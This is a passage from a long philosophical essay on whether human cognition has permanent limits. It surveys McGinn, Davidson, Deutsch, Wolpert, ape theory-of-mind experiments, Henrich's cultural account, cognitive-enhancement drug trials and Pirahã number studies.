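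In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn defines a type of mind as *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Closure is relative to the type of mind, so what is closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and what is closed to a monkey may be open to us. Closure also has no bearing on what exists, since electrons exist even though monkeys presumably cannot form the idea of one.

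McGinn's clearest illustration is an imaginary mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do, so that every idea it has copies something it has perceived. Such a mind could never think about atoms, because it never perceives one. But it could notice effects that atoms explain, such as sugar vanishing into a cup of tea and making it sweet, and be permanently puzzled by them. McGinn argues that a mind may therefore recognise a problem it cannot solve. This weakens the argument that we would not notice whatever we lack, because we could encounter the gap as a puzzle.

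McGinn believes that humans are in this position over how the brain produces consciousness. We can observe our experiences through introspection, but not how they depend on the brain, and we don't find experiences when we examine brain tissue. He also argues that a being can form a concept of a kind of conscious experience only if it has experiences of that kind, which is the possession premise restricted to consciousness. If we fully understood how brains produce experience, we would understand how a bat's brain produces the bat's experience. That would require us to grasp what the bat's experience is like, which we can't do, so McGinn concludes that humans can't reach the full theory.

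In *The Modularity of Mind*, Jerry Fodor (1983) discusses a more general limit, which he calls "epistemic boundedness". The thesis is that the mind's built-in structure limits the kinds of problems humans can solve, and hence the kinds of things they can know. He thinks this applies to any mind with a definite structure, however it came about, so a machine or an angel would have blind spots too.

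A fixed structure can produce endlessly many thoughts, as English grammar produces endlessly many sentences, but this doesn't refute Fodor. An endless series can still leave things out, as the even numbers leave out the odd ones. Still, his conclusion does not follow from fixed structure alone, because some fixed structures are very flexible. A computer's circuits stay the same whether it is playing chess or forecasting the weather. People can also borrow concepts that they could not have built themselves. Most of us can wonder how many quarks are in a proton while relying on physicists to know what a quark is. Borrowing helps individuals more than the species, since somebody has to have the concept first, but it means that one person's limits are a poor guide to what humans can think about.

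### Would we have any reason to call it thinking?

Donald Davidson attacked the idea of thoughts beyond our reach in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, published the same year as Nagel's paper. A conceptual scheme is a way of sorting the world into kinds of things. Davidson ties having a scheme to having a language, and holds that people share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. So people with a scheme wholly different from ours would have a language we could not translate.

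But we would need some reason to think that it was a language. To hear noises as speech, we have to take the speaker to mean and believe something. We work out what he means and believes by noticing which noises he makes in which circumstances, and by assuming that he is mostly right about what is in front of him. If he regularly makes one sound when rain starts and another when it stops, we have begun to translate. Davidson says that if this never works, the failure is just as much evidence that he isn't speaking at all.

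Davidson argues that we cannot understand what it is for a sentence in another language to be true unless we can translate it. For example, we explain what makes "Schnee ist weiss" true by saying, in English, that snow is white. This is his reply to a defender of alien schemes who says that the noises could be true even if we cannot translate them. He also considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that he is translating from Plutonian, which we cannot translate. The Saturnian's report seems to show that there is an untranslatable language, but Davidson replies that we would have to start wondering whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly.

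Nagel replies by returning to the permanent nine-year-olds. Suppose one of them takes up philosophy and wonders whether there are things about the world that people like him could never understand. We can translate what he says, and we know that there are such things. If a colleague used Davidson's argument to persuade him that he was talking nonsense, the colleague would be wrong. Nagel sees no reason why the same words should be nonsense when we say them about ourselves.

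Davidson's argument is strongest when translation fails completely, but a superior mind's language might be partly translatable. The imaginary examiners who have no theory of mind can talk to other people about cats, baskets and the way to school, so they have good reason to think those people speak a language. They can't understand words such as "thinks" and "believes", but it would be odd for them to conclude that these words aren't language. Davidson also discusses partial failure, and argues that we could never say for certain whether the speaker has a different concept or just a different belief. This does make it hard for the examiners to describe the others' concepts, and they might decide that "thinks" is a clumsy word for "saw last". But it gives them no reason to deny that the others have a concept they themselves lack, especially once the others keep guessing correctly who will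 walk to an empty basket.

### Can humans understand any explanation?

The physicist David Deutsch, who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, calls people "universal explainers" in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He compares them to universal computers. An adding machine can only add, but a machine that can follow any program can do whatever any other computer does, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that humans have crossed a similar threshold in their ability to create explanations. A superior mind could be faster than ours and remember more, but we could make up for both with technology, and there would be no explanation that it could understand and we could not. He thinks that believing in such explanations is much like believing in the supernatural.

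"Enough time and memory" can mean more than any human has. Someone who read 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would read about five billion words in seventy years, so nobody could finish a longer explanation at that rate. Even a short explanation may require the reader to hold many connected ideas in mind at once. A person who could hold only two would struggle with a point that depends on the relation between three, even with good notes. Deutsch can say that these are differences in degree, and in a sense they are, but that makes little difference to someone trying to understand the explanation.

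Running a program is also different from understanding it. Suppose someone wrote out a superior mind as a program and gave us paper, pencils and a few million years to work through it by hand. We would produce all its answers but, like the man in Searle's room, might understand none of them. The universality of computers guarantees only that we could follow the steps, so Deutsch needs a further argument to show that we would understand them. His best evidence is that people have often come to understand things that nothing in their evolution prepared them for.

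In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) imagine alien anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago and report that humans have evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds. The aliens conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since, but humans now understand curved space-time. The prediction failed because the aliens considered only unaided brains and left out writing, mathematics and the ability of many people to work on one problem. Boudry and his colleagues take seriously the possibility that human thought is extensible in the way a universal computer is, but they do not claim to have proved it.

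The story should make anyone wary of announcing a permanent limit. It is weaker evidence that no such limit exists, because problems that humans could not formulate would be missing from the history of science, just as undiscovered capacities are.

### Having a theory without grasping it

McGinn's case depends heavily on how bewildering consciousness is. The bewilderment is real, but Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that it is at most evidence that we cannot grasp a theory of consciousness intuitively (psychological closure). In their view, it does not show that we cannot produce a true theory at all (representational closure), which is what McGinn claims.

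A four-dimensional cube, or tesseract, shows the difference. Nobody can picture one the way everybody can picture a cube, but we can work out what it must be like. When a square slides out of its own plane, it traces out a cube, with eight corners and twelve edges. When a cube slides in a fourth direction, it traces out a tesseract. The cube's starting and ending positions together have sixteen corners and twenty-four edges, and each of its eight corners traces one more edge as it moves, so the tesseract has sixteen corners and thirty-two edges. The reasoning is easy and the answer is certain, but we still can't picture the fourth direction.

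Quantum mechanics is a less clear-cut example. Physicists can predict the behaviour of particles with great accuracy, yet Richard Feynman said that nobody understands the theory. Vlerick and Boudry take this to show that people can have a true theory, or something close to one, without ever understanding it intuitively. People can also easily grasp a false theory, such as the idea that the sun goes round the earth. Vlerick and Boudry therefore think we can't use the feeling of understanding to judge whether a subject is closed to us.

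Their distinction matches the one between describing a capacity and imagining it, and it suggests that we might learn to describe a previously unknown capacity without ever being able to imagine it. It also shows what is wrong with McGinn's argument about bats. He assumes that a theory of how the bat's brain produces its experience would have to convey that experience. But a theory might instead identify which brain processes go with which experiences, and let us predict what a bat can tell apart, while we still didn't know how those experiences feel. McGinn would answer that this leaves out what he wanted explained. He may have a point about consciousness, since how it feels is part of the subject. But the theory would be enough for a cognitive capacity, where the question is what a being can do with information.

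Even the limits on what people find intuitive may shift. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2021), in *Demystifying mysteries*, argue that people get used to strange ideas by comparing them with familiar ones, and that they can combine these comparisons with no obvious limit. For example, Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which Newton had made easier to accept by imagining a cannonball fired so fast from a mountain top that it never lands. Rutherford's picture helped physicists, though they later had to give it up. Boudry and colleagues expect that if human understanding has a limit, reaching it will feel like walking into a swamp, where each step is harder than the last, rather than hitting a wall.

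Vlerick and Boudry also try to shift the burden of proof to anyone who declares a mystery permanent. That person, they argue, should show that no possible combination of tools, metaphors and collaborators will ever help. This is fair to ask of McGinn, who named a particular mystery, but too much to ask of Nagel, who claims only that there are probably some truths we cannot reach, without claiming to know which. Vlerick and Boudry have shown that McGinn's argument fails, but they admit in a footnote that they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything.

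### Wolpert's endless ladders

David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that mathematics suggests how limited we are. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022; revised 2024) takes the form of twelve questions. Part of his case comes from evolution and other species. The part about logic begins with the idea that our universe might be a computer simulation. Wolpert asks whether the beings who run it could answer questions that the beings inside it never could, and he offers two mathematical comparisons.

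One comes from Kurt Gödel's work on formal systems. A formal system is a list of starting assumptions, or axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. In 1931, Gödel proved that if such a system is free of contradictions, has rules that a machine could check and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. He constructed one that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system proved it, the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only true statements, this statement is true but has no proof there.

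We can fill this gap by adding the statement as a new axiom, but Gödel's method then gives another statement that the stronger system cannot prove. We can add that one too, and so on without end. None of these systems can prove that it is free of contradictions, although a stronger one can prove this about a weaker one. Wolpert compares minds to these systems. On this comparison, however much we improved our brains, there would be stronger minds that could prove things we could not.

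A human mind may not stand on any particular rung, since mathematicians sometimes adopt new axioms when they see a good reason to. But even if one system did capture everything humans could ever prove, the statement it could not prove would still be about whole numbers and written in the same notation as the others. Beings on a higher rung would know whether the statement was true, and we would not, but understanding it would require no concept that we lack.

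Wolpert's other comparison uses Turing machines, Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A machine could solve this problem for ordinary Turing machines if it had an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers such questions at once. It could then settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes and which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. The machine would ask the oracle whether a program ever stops if it checks these numbers in order and stops only when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. But the machine could not solve the halting problem for machines with oracles like its own. That would require a stronger oracle, and a machine with the stronger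 oracle would face the same problem again.

Wolpert describes a similar ladder for problems that a computer could solve, but only by running for an impractically long time. An oracle makes some of them quick to solve, a better oracle makes more of them quick, and he treats each machine as strictly stronger than the one before. For the best-known ladder of this kind, the polynomial hierarchy, this is widely believed but unproven. If every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, all the machines in that hierarchy would be equally powerful. In the ladder built on the halting problem, each machine is provably stronger than the one before.

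Machines with oracles come closer than Gödel's systems to a capacity with no human counterpart, because a person could not do what an oracle does, however long they worked. When Turing introduced oracles in 1939, he specified exactly what one would do but not how it would do it. Mathematicians have since proved much about what machines with oracles could and could not achieve. Turing and these mathematicians thus anticipated a capacity that may be physically impossible, in the sense that they said beforehand what it would accomplish.

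After his tenth question, Wolpert sets aside Gödel's theorems and the oracle hierarchies because he can describe these kinds of ignorance, and he is looking for things we could not even conceive. The hierarchies show that there can be questions we understand but will never settle. He needs a different argument to show that a kind of thought is beyond us.

### Is mathematics confined by language?

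That argument starts from the written form of mathematics. "1 + 1 = 2" is a row of five symbols, and a proof is a finite list of such rows, with symbols drawn from a finite stock. Ordinary speech and writing have the same form. Wolpert is suspicious of the view, held by some people, that by a happy accident a tool we developed for talking to each other is also right for stating the laws of nature. An ant that understood the world through scent trails might think itself lucky that they capture everything there is, and would never notice what they leave out.

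Wolpert finds another hint in category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents most of the others in terms of objects and arrows between them. Mathematicians admire it for revealing a hidden simplicity in mathematics, but Wolpert wonders whether it reflects the simplicity of their own minds. We may lack ideas as basic as the idea of a question. A single-celled paramecium cannot have that idea, and we would understand little without it.

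Wolpert tries to describe what a different mathematics would be like. It might have proofs that never end, or proofs whose steps form a continuous line, so that between any two steps there is always another. It might be partly random. Some of this already exists. Logicians study infinitely long sentences, for example, but they use finite descriptions to do it. Wolpert concludes that "we can only construct structures that point at those extensions" and cannot take them in directly.

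There is a less worrying explanation for the form of mathematics. Turing pointed out in 1936 that with infinitely many different symbols, some would be so alike that a reader could not tell them apart. Proofs are finite because someone has to be able to finish checking them. Both reasons would apply to any beings with limited eyesight and limited time who wanted to correct each other's mistakes, even if their history were nothing like ours. So our mathematics may have this form more because we are finite than because we are human.

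A finite string can also hold far more than conversation. It can hold a digital photograph, a recording of a symphony, or a complete map of an ant's scent trails. The format leaves out only what no finite amount of information can capture, such as most real numbers. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than finite strings, so for most of them no program, however long, will print out the digits one by one. We can't single these numbers out by a rule, but we know they exist, we can prove things about them, and the concept of a real number covers them as well as it covers 3. Here too, we can describe them in general but not in particular.

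Wolpert's essay is itself a finite string of symbols, and he admits that his argument may therefore be incomplete by its own standards. He replies that the bare possibility of some inexpressible truth that would overturn the argument is no reason to reject it. Physicists likewise ignore the minute chance, which quantum mechanics allows, that a lion will appear beside them on the sofa. The reply is reasonable, but it also applies to his conclusion that reality might have features no sentence could express. That is also a bare possibility, and he concedes that we can't settle whether reality has such features with the reasoning we have.

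### Imagining a superior capacity and knowing that one is possible

Wolpert suggests that some of what we call random may only look random to us, and that a better mind might predict it. Physicists can say how many atoms in a sample of radium will decay in a given time, but not which ones or exactly when. Suppose a being told us to the second when each atom would decay. We could check its list with a Geiger counter, and after a few hundred correct predictions we would be sure that it could do something we could not.

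On Nagel's view, we could know that the being predicts the decays, but very little about what it is like to be that being. If it perceived the coming decays through some sense of its own, we could say that this was a kind of perception, but no more than that. On McGinn's view, we might be unable to grasp the theory the being used, though we could still see what it was a theory of. Fodor's claim would make the existence of such a theory unsurprising, but would not help us guess its content.

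Davidson would accept the Geiger counter as evidence that the being has an ability. He would credit it with thoughts about radium only if we could interpret some of what it said. We could start to do this, because its predictions are about atoms and times that we can identify ourselves. Deutsch would tell us to keep asking questions. He thinks that if the being had an explanation, we could learn it, and we could then imagine its mind well enough as a faster version of our own. He does not think we could have worked out its ideas beforehand, because anyone who fully foresees a new idea already has it.

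Given Vlerick and Boudry's distinction, the most likely outcome is that the being gives us its equations and we learn to predict decays ourselves, but nobody ever gets a feel for why the equations work. Wolpert fears that no string of symbols could express the explanation, so the being would have no equations to give us and we would be left with the list of decay times.

Such a being may also be impossible. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when an atom decays. Vlerick and Boudry note that if a process really is undetermined, even a godlike mind could not predict it with certainty, and our failure to predict it is not a defect in us. We can describe exactly what the capacity would do and how we would test for it without knowing whether anything could have it.

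## Does the gap between animals and humans tell us about a gap above humans?

Nobody has met a being that can predict when a radium atom will decay, but we can observe animals that lack human capacities. A dog sees its food tin every day but cannot conceive how anyone made it. As far as we can tell, it doesn't know that there is anything about the tin it fails to understand. Perhaps there is also something that humans cannot conceive of and do not suspect they are missing.

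Wolpert uses his dog to draw the analogy in *A sliver of reality*, a 2022 magazine essay that the Santa Fe Institute has excerpted. He doubts that the dog can imagine that its food tins are made from processed rocks, or that the white lines lengthening in the sky come from machines also made from rocks. He asks whether the dog could ever know that such ideas exist, then wonders about ideas whose existence he himself could never suspect.

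Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, finds a much older version of this thought in William James, published in 1895. James's terrier bites a boy, and the boy's father demands damages. The dog may be in the room throughout the negotiations and see the money change hands, but it has no inkling that any of this has to do with it. McGinn's imaginary mind is at least puzzled by the vanishing sugar. The terrier's ignorance is more worrying because the dog has seen everything and isn't puzzled at all.

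Demircioglu compares the analogy to an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who inferred that other planets might have life because, like the earth, they get light from the sun and have moons. That was a reason to take the possibility seriously, but hardly a reason to believe it. A dog's limits are a similar reason to take human limits seriously, because evolution produced both minds, and neither needed to understand everything. Wolpert thinks other species support a much more confident conclusion.

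### Laplace's rule and the other species

Wolpert asks whether each other species that has ever lived had all the cognitive abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. For billions of species the answer is no, since none of their members could understand certain parts of human science. Our own species is the only one whose answer we don't know. Wolpert applies Laplace's rule of succession, admitting that the argument is crude, and concludes that humans are overwhelmingly likely to lack some of the needed abilities too.

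The rule is for someone who has seen an event happen on all of *n* occasions and knows nothing else about how often it happens. It gives the probability that the event will happen next time as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The derivation starts by treating every value of the event's unknown probability, *p*, between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of seeing the event *n* times in a row is *p*ⁿ, so seeing this makes high values of *p* more credible than low ones. The probability that the event will happen next time is the new average of *p*, which is the integral of *p*ⁿ⁺¹ from 0 to 1, or 1/(*n* + 2), divided by the integral of *p*ⁿ over the same range, or 1/(*n* + 1).

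Someone who draws eight red balls from a bag, putting each one back, should assign a probability of 9/10 to the next ball being red. By the same reasoning, if a billion species each lack some cognitive capacity, the chance that humans lack none is about one in a billion.

Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. He assumed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, which made the odds 1,826,214 to one that it would rise tomorrow. He immediately added that anyone who understood *why* the sun rises would put the odds far higher. The rule is sensible only for someone who has only a count, and we know much more than that about humans and other species.

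One objection is that species are related, so they are not independent trials. The roughly 400,000 known species of beetle, for example, inherited much the same nervous system from a common ancestor. Correcting for this lowers the rule's estimate less than one might expect. If only ten groups of animals count as independent, the rule still gives 11/12, or about 92%, and one group would give two-thirds. But the rule gives one-half before anyone has looked at any species, so a good part of these figures comes from the starting assumption.

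A worse problem is how Wolpert scores the species. We know that a dog doesn't fully understand reality because it lacks something that humans understand. Humans cannot fail this test, because it only checks for things they already understand. The other species would fail in exactly the same way whether humans understood everything or only a sliver of reality, so we can't infer from their failures which is true. Similarly, a woman who owns more books than anyone else in her village might notice that each of her neighbours lacks a book she has, but she could not work out from this whether there is a book she lacks.

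The rule also goes wrong wherever humans are unusual. No other species has written a book, so a strict application of Laplace's rule would imply that humans almost certainly haven't either. Wolpert could reply that we can check whether humans write books, but not whether we understand everything. That is true, but he singled humans out because of their science, so he can hardly treat them as a randomly drawn species when the question is about scientific ability.

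None of this makes it likely that humans have every cognitive capacity. We have the same kind of support for thinking that they lack some as Reid had for life on other planets.

### The growing range of capacities

Wolpert also has two arguments from evolution. The first is that brains use far more energy for their weight than almost any other organ, so natural selection should give an animal few abilities that aren't useful enough to justify the energy they take. If a complete science requires an ability that neither helped our ancestors survive nor arose as a side effect of one that did, we should expect to lack that ability, and our science would never be complete.

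The weakness of this argument is that it supposes an ability nobody can name. Humans have already gained a great deal of ability as a side effect of evolution. We can do particle physics, for example, although our ancestors on the savannah had no use for it. Wolpert devotes several of his twelve questions to this problem.

The other argument concerns the whole living world. Wolpert treats sensing, remembering and planning as different types of cognitive capacity. He thinks that the set of types found across all living organisms has grown over the history of life and, mass extinctions aside, has never shrunk. If the trend continues, future organisms will have types of capacity that no living species has. (The philosopher Nicholas Agar extrapolates in a similar way from known levels of moral status to higher ones.) Wolpert suggests that new types might arise when organisms combine into larger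 units. Single cells once combined into animals that could do far more with information than a cell could, and human societies can do things that no member could do alone.

This argument improves on the one from Laplace's rule, because it doesn't require us to score other species by human science or assume that humans are typical. But nobody has made the count. We can estimate the size of a brain from a fossil skull, but we learn very little about what the animal could do with information, so a capacity that died out with the only species that had it would probably leave no trace. The total also depends on how finely we divide the types. Echolocation might be its own type or another way of sensing, and we can't tell which from the evidence.

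If we count finely, other animals already have capacities that humans lack. Wolpert thinks that any one species has only a small fraction of all the types. Some fish sense electric fields, and a dog can tell by smell who walked down the street an hour ago, but nobody concludes that the fish and the dog stand above us. In the analogy with the food tin, minds are on a ladder, with humans a rung or more above dogs and perhaps something else above humans. The variety of animal capacities is better evidence that minds differ in many directions than that the ladder continues. As evidence that it continues, we would want a species with everything we have and something further, and we know of none.

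### Do apes know what others believe?

These arguments assume we know what other animals lack. We can be fairly sure they lack metallurgy, but we are much less sure they lack theory of mind, even though researchers have been testing apes for it for nearly fifty years.

In 1978, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah short films of a man with a problem, such as bananas he couldn't reach, and let her choose between photographs. She usually chose the one that showed a solution. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that she understood what the man was trying to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others replied that a better test would use somebody with a false belief, and Wimmer and Perner published such a test for children five years later.

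For decades apes failed such tests when they had to choose where to look for food. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) used a less demanding test, in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans only had to watch short films. In one film, a costumed character called King Kong attacks a man and hides in one of two haystacks. King Kong then moves to the other haystack and finally runs away, and the man comes back to look for him. The researchers recorded which haystack each ape looked at first as the man approached.

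Since King Kong had gone, an ape could not get the answer right by looking at where he really was. In one version the man saw King Kong change haystacks and then left for a moment, and in the other he missed the change, so the right answer was sometimes the first hiding place and sometimes the last. As the man approached, 30 of the 40 apes looked at one of the haystacks, and 20 of these looked first at the one where he wrongly believed King Kong was. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In a second film, which used a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the right box, which is much less likely to happen by guessing. The result was clearer still for the 29 apes that took part in both experiments.

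Krupenye and colleagues admit that an ape could do this by following the imaginary examiners' rule that people search for things where they last saw them. So in 2019, Kano and colleagues used a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some apes had learned up close that it was see-through, and others that it was solid. Only the apes that had learned it was solid expected a man behind it to have missed what happened in front of him. An ape could still be following a rule, but the rule would have to include what someone else can see, which the ape could judge only from its own experience.

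Krupenye and colleagues copied the design of their test from a well-known experiment with two-year-olds. In 2021, a team that included two of the original researchers repeated that experiment with 160 toddlers. Only about half looked to the correct place, even when the person they were watching had no false belief. This makes it harder to say what an anticipatory look measures in any species, though it doesn't show that the apes' result was a fluke.

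Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested a deliberate behavior, pointing. A bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. Its human partner, who would give it the food if he found it, sat behind a barrier with or without a window. After the barrier came down, the partner said "Hmm, where is the [food]?" and waited ten seconds. The bonobos pointed to the food more often, and sooner, when he had not seen where it was hidden.

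The experiment tested only three bonobos. Catherine Crockford, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), says at least two of them showed the effect and would like more apes tested. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offers a simpler explanation. In training, the bonobos had learned that a partner who saw where the food was hidden would give it to them without any pointing. When he hadn't seen and they didn't point, they got the food only about a third of the time. They might therefore have learned when pointing helps them get food without considering what he knew. Townrow and Krupenye looked for signs of learning during the experiment and found none, but this doesn't rule out learning beforehand.

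The dispute matters for the analogy because what we can infer about minds superior to ours depends on whether other animals differ from us in degree or in kind. According to a summary printed with Krupenye and colleagues' paper, their result suggests that humans differ from other species in degree. If that is right about theory of mind, apes give us a reason to expect a superior mind to have more of this capacity, but no particular reason to expect a new kind of capacity. If Tauzin is right that some of theory of mind is specific to humans, apes are a real example of creatures that lack a kind of capacity another species has.

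### Measuring animals against an ideal human

Researchers have often underestimated animals by giving them tests that suit people. The primatologist Frans de Waal gives examples in his history of animal cognition, which Asterisk discusses. Gibbons seemed unable to use tools because they ignored the ones that experimenters laid on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their long hands, which are good for swinging, make it hard to pick things up from a flat surface. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch instead, the gibbons used them without difficulty. Elephants failed to recognise themselves in mirrors that were too small for them.

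De Waal also argues that comparisons between apes and children are unfair. A child usually sits on a parent's lap and takes instructions from another human, while an ape may sit behind bars and face a tester of a different species. For years chimpanzees seemed poor at recognising faces, but researchers had tested them with human faces. They did very well when shown chimpanzee faces.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a subtler mistake, *anthropofabulation*, which is judging animals by an exaggerated idea of what humans do. For example, the objection that apes might only be following a rule about where people last saw things assumes that humans in the same situation would reason about beliefs. Perhaps they sometimes do, but a person watching a man walk towards two haystacks may well use the rule too. A poor test score should also not count so heavily against an ape when 160 toddlers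 can do badly and nobody doubts that they will grow up to understand minds.

De Waal and Buckner's warnings suggest that the gap between animals and humans is probably smaller, and less well measured, than the story of the food tin makes it seem. Neither claims that apes are our equals, and it is just as easy to overestimate animals, as the admirers of Clever Hans did. The warnings also apply to the question of a gap above us. Researchers who could miss a gibbon's ability because of where they put the tools could easily miss something much less familiar.

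Wolpert considers whether another species might already have a science that we are too limited to notice. He thinks not, because such a species would have transformed the planet to suit itself, as we have. But he acknowledges that a whale might understand a great deal and lack the hands to act on it. This is a fair objection, though it gives us no reason to think that any whale does understand that much.

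### Differences between people and dogs

Humans have wondered for centuries what they are missing, which no dog has ever done. Dennett and another philosopher, Uriah Kriegel, think this difference means that the gap between animals and humans is not analogous to a gap above humans. In their view, animals can't reach certain answers because they don't understand the questions. Humans do understand questions, and Kriegel holds that understanding a question includes understanding its possible answers.

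Kriegel's claim seems too strong. Nagel understood the question of what it is like to be a bat but thought the answer was beyond him. Demircioglu also points out that understanding a question takes little. Someone who asks "What is that property that physicists call space-time?" has asked about space-time, but may be no more able than the dog to understand the answer.

Demircioglu's main reply is that some limits on animals have nothing to do with language. Dennett himself accepts that a chimpanzee may readily grasp things that a dog can't. Neither animal seems to ask questions, so something else must explain the difference, and whatever it is could also limit humans. Wolpert would go further and say that questions may themselves be a limited tool, as following chemical trails is for a paramecium.

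Asking questions lets humans do something about their ignorance, though it doesn't prove that they can find all the answers. A person who wonders how a tin is made can look it up, ask someone who works in a factory, or cut the tin open. People can also write down what they learn so that the next person doesn't have to start again. Unlike dogs, they can build instruments to detect things their senses can't, such as gravitational waves, one of Boudry's examples in The Conversation.

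Wolpert accepts that culture and technology reinforce each other and have enormously enlarged our abilities, but he doubts that they have given us any wholly new ones. An X-ray machine, for example, turns something invisible into a picture that human eyes can see. If all our tools work like this, they extend the capacities we started with and may never take us beyond them. He could be right, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against him. For example, writing lets people follow arguments that nobody could keep in their head, and we could call this either a new capacity or simply a better memory.

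### Brains or culture?

The food tin example has another complication. Hardly anyone who opens a tin could make one, because that takes miners, smelters, chemists and people who build rolling mills, none of whom knows the whole job. A person alone with a heap of iron ore would probably get no further than a dog would. When we say that humans understand the tin and dogs don't, we are comparing one dog with a very large number of people, many of them from earlier generations.

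The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) that humans owe most of their achievements less to individual cleverness than to cumulative culture, in which each generation learns from others and adds a little. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely. Burke and Wills left out some of the steps in preparing it, which probably allowed an enzyme in the plant to destroy their vitamin B1, and they died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers' brains were no worse than those of the Yandruwandha, but they didn't know the full preparation method, which no single person had worked out.

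A 2007 experiment supports Henrich's view. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a long series of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but they did far better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because other animals don't acquire it by living with us. In 1931, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee called Gua at home alongside their son. She learned to use a spoon but never said a word. Henrich agrees that something about human brains must make the difference, and thinks they evolved largely to learn from other people. Steven Pinker gives more weight to individual reasoning, such as working out how an animal will behave and designing a trap for it, and sees culture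 as a way of sharing the results.

If Pinker is closer to the truth, a change in the brain made it possible for humans to have thoughts that no amount of teaching could give a chimpanzee. A further change might make possible thoughts that no amount of teaching could give us. The analogy with the dog requires this kind of gap.

If Henrich is closer to the truth, the largest gap we know about in detail is between people. Nobody alive 40,000 years ago could have understood a page of a modern physics textbook, but a baby born then and raised today probably could. A more advanced mind might likewise be ahead of us mainly because of what others had taught it, in which case we could catch up by learning, as Deutsch expects.

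There may also be a middle case, in which a group has the next cognitive capacity but no member can follow all of it. Wolpert's remark about cells and societies suggests this possibility. The people who make tins are already partly in this position, because each of them understands one stage and trusts the others with the rest.

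## Does improving human cognition show what lies beyond it?

People have tried to improve their minds in both ways that Pinker and Henrich describe, by changing the brain and by adding to what they can learn from others. If either method had produced a new capacity, we could study how it arose and whether anyone could have described it beforehand.

### What smart drugs do

Healthy people who want to think better often take modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, or methylphenidate (Ritalin), a treatment for ADHD. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared these drugs or d-amphetamine with a placebo in people who were not sleep-deprived. Modafinil raised test scores by 0.12 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Methylphenidate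 raised them by 0.21, enough to reach about the 58th. The largest effect was methylphenidate's effect on recall, which would move the same person to about the 67th. D-amphetamine had no detectable effect.

Even these gains may not carry over to ordinary tasks. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports a trial in which 75 students studied short texts and sat an exam the next day. Those who took only placebos averaged 6.4 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who took methylphenidate before studying and 7.0 for those who took it before the exam. These differences could easily be due to chance. With about 25 students in each group, the trial could have missed a gain as small as the one Roberts and colleagues found, so it is mainly evidence against a large benefit.

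In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used a harder task, in which people tried to pack a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed within a limit. On any of the three drugs, people took more time and more steps but packed less valuable knapsacks. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

Mihailov and Dragomir (2018) point out in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?* that such drugs work within the existing range of human capacities. We might learn little about new capacities even from a much better drug. If it raised someone's memory from the 50th percentile to the 99th, she would have the kind of memory that one person in a hundred already has, and we could learn about it by asking those people.

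### Counting without number words

Cultural tools have improved human cognition far more than drugs have. Number words are a good example because some people live without them, such as the Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, asked seven Pirahã to lay out as many batteries as there were objects in front of him. They were fairly accurate up to two or three and got worse beyond that. Gordon concluded that people without a counting system cannot represent larger numbers exactly.

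In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues repeated the tests with fourteen Pirahã adults, who had to match spools of thread with balloons. The participants were right in 54 of 56 trials when the spools stayed in view in an even row, but in only 24 of 56 when an experimenter first hid the spools behind a folder. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's batteries had rolled around on an uneven surface. They also found that the word Gordon had translated as "one" could refer to as many as six spools, so the language seems to have no word even for one.

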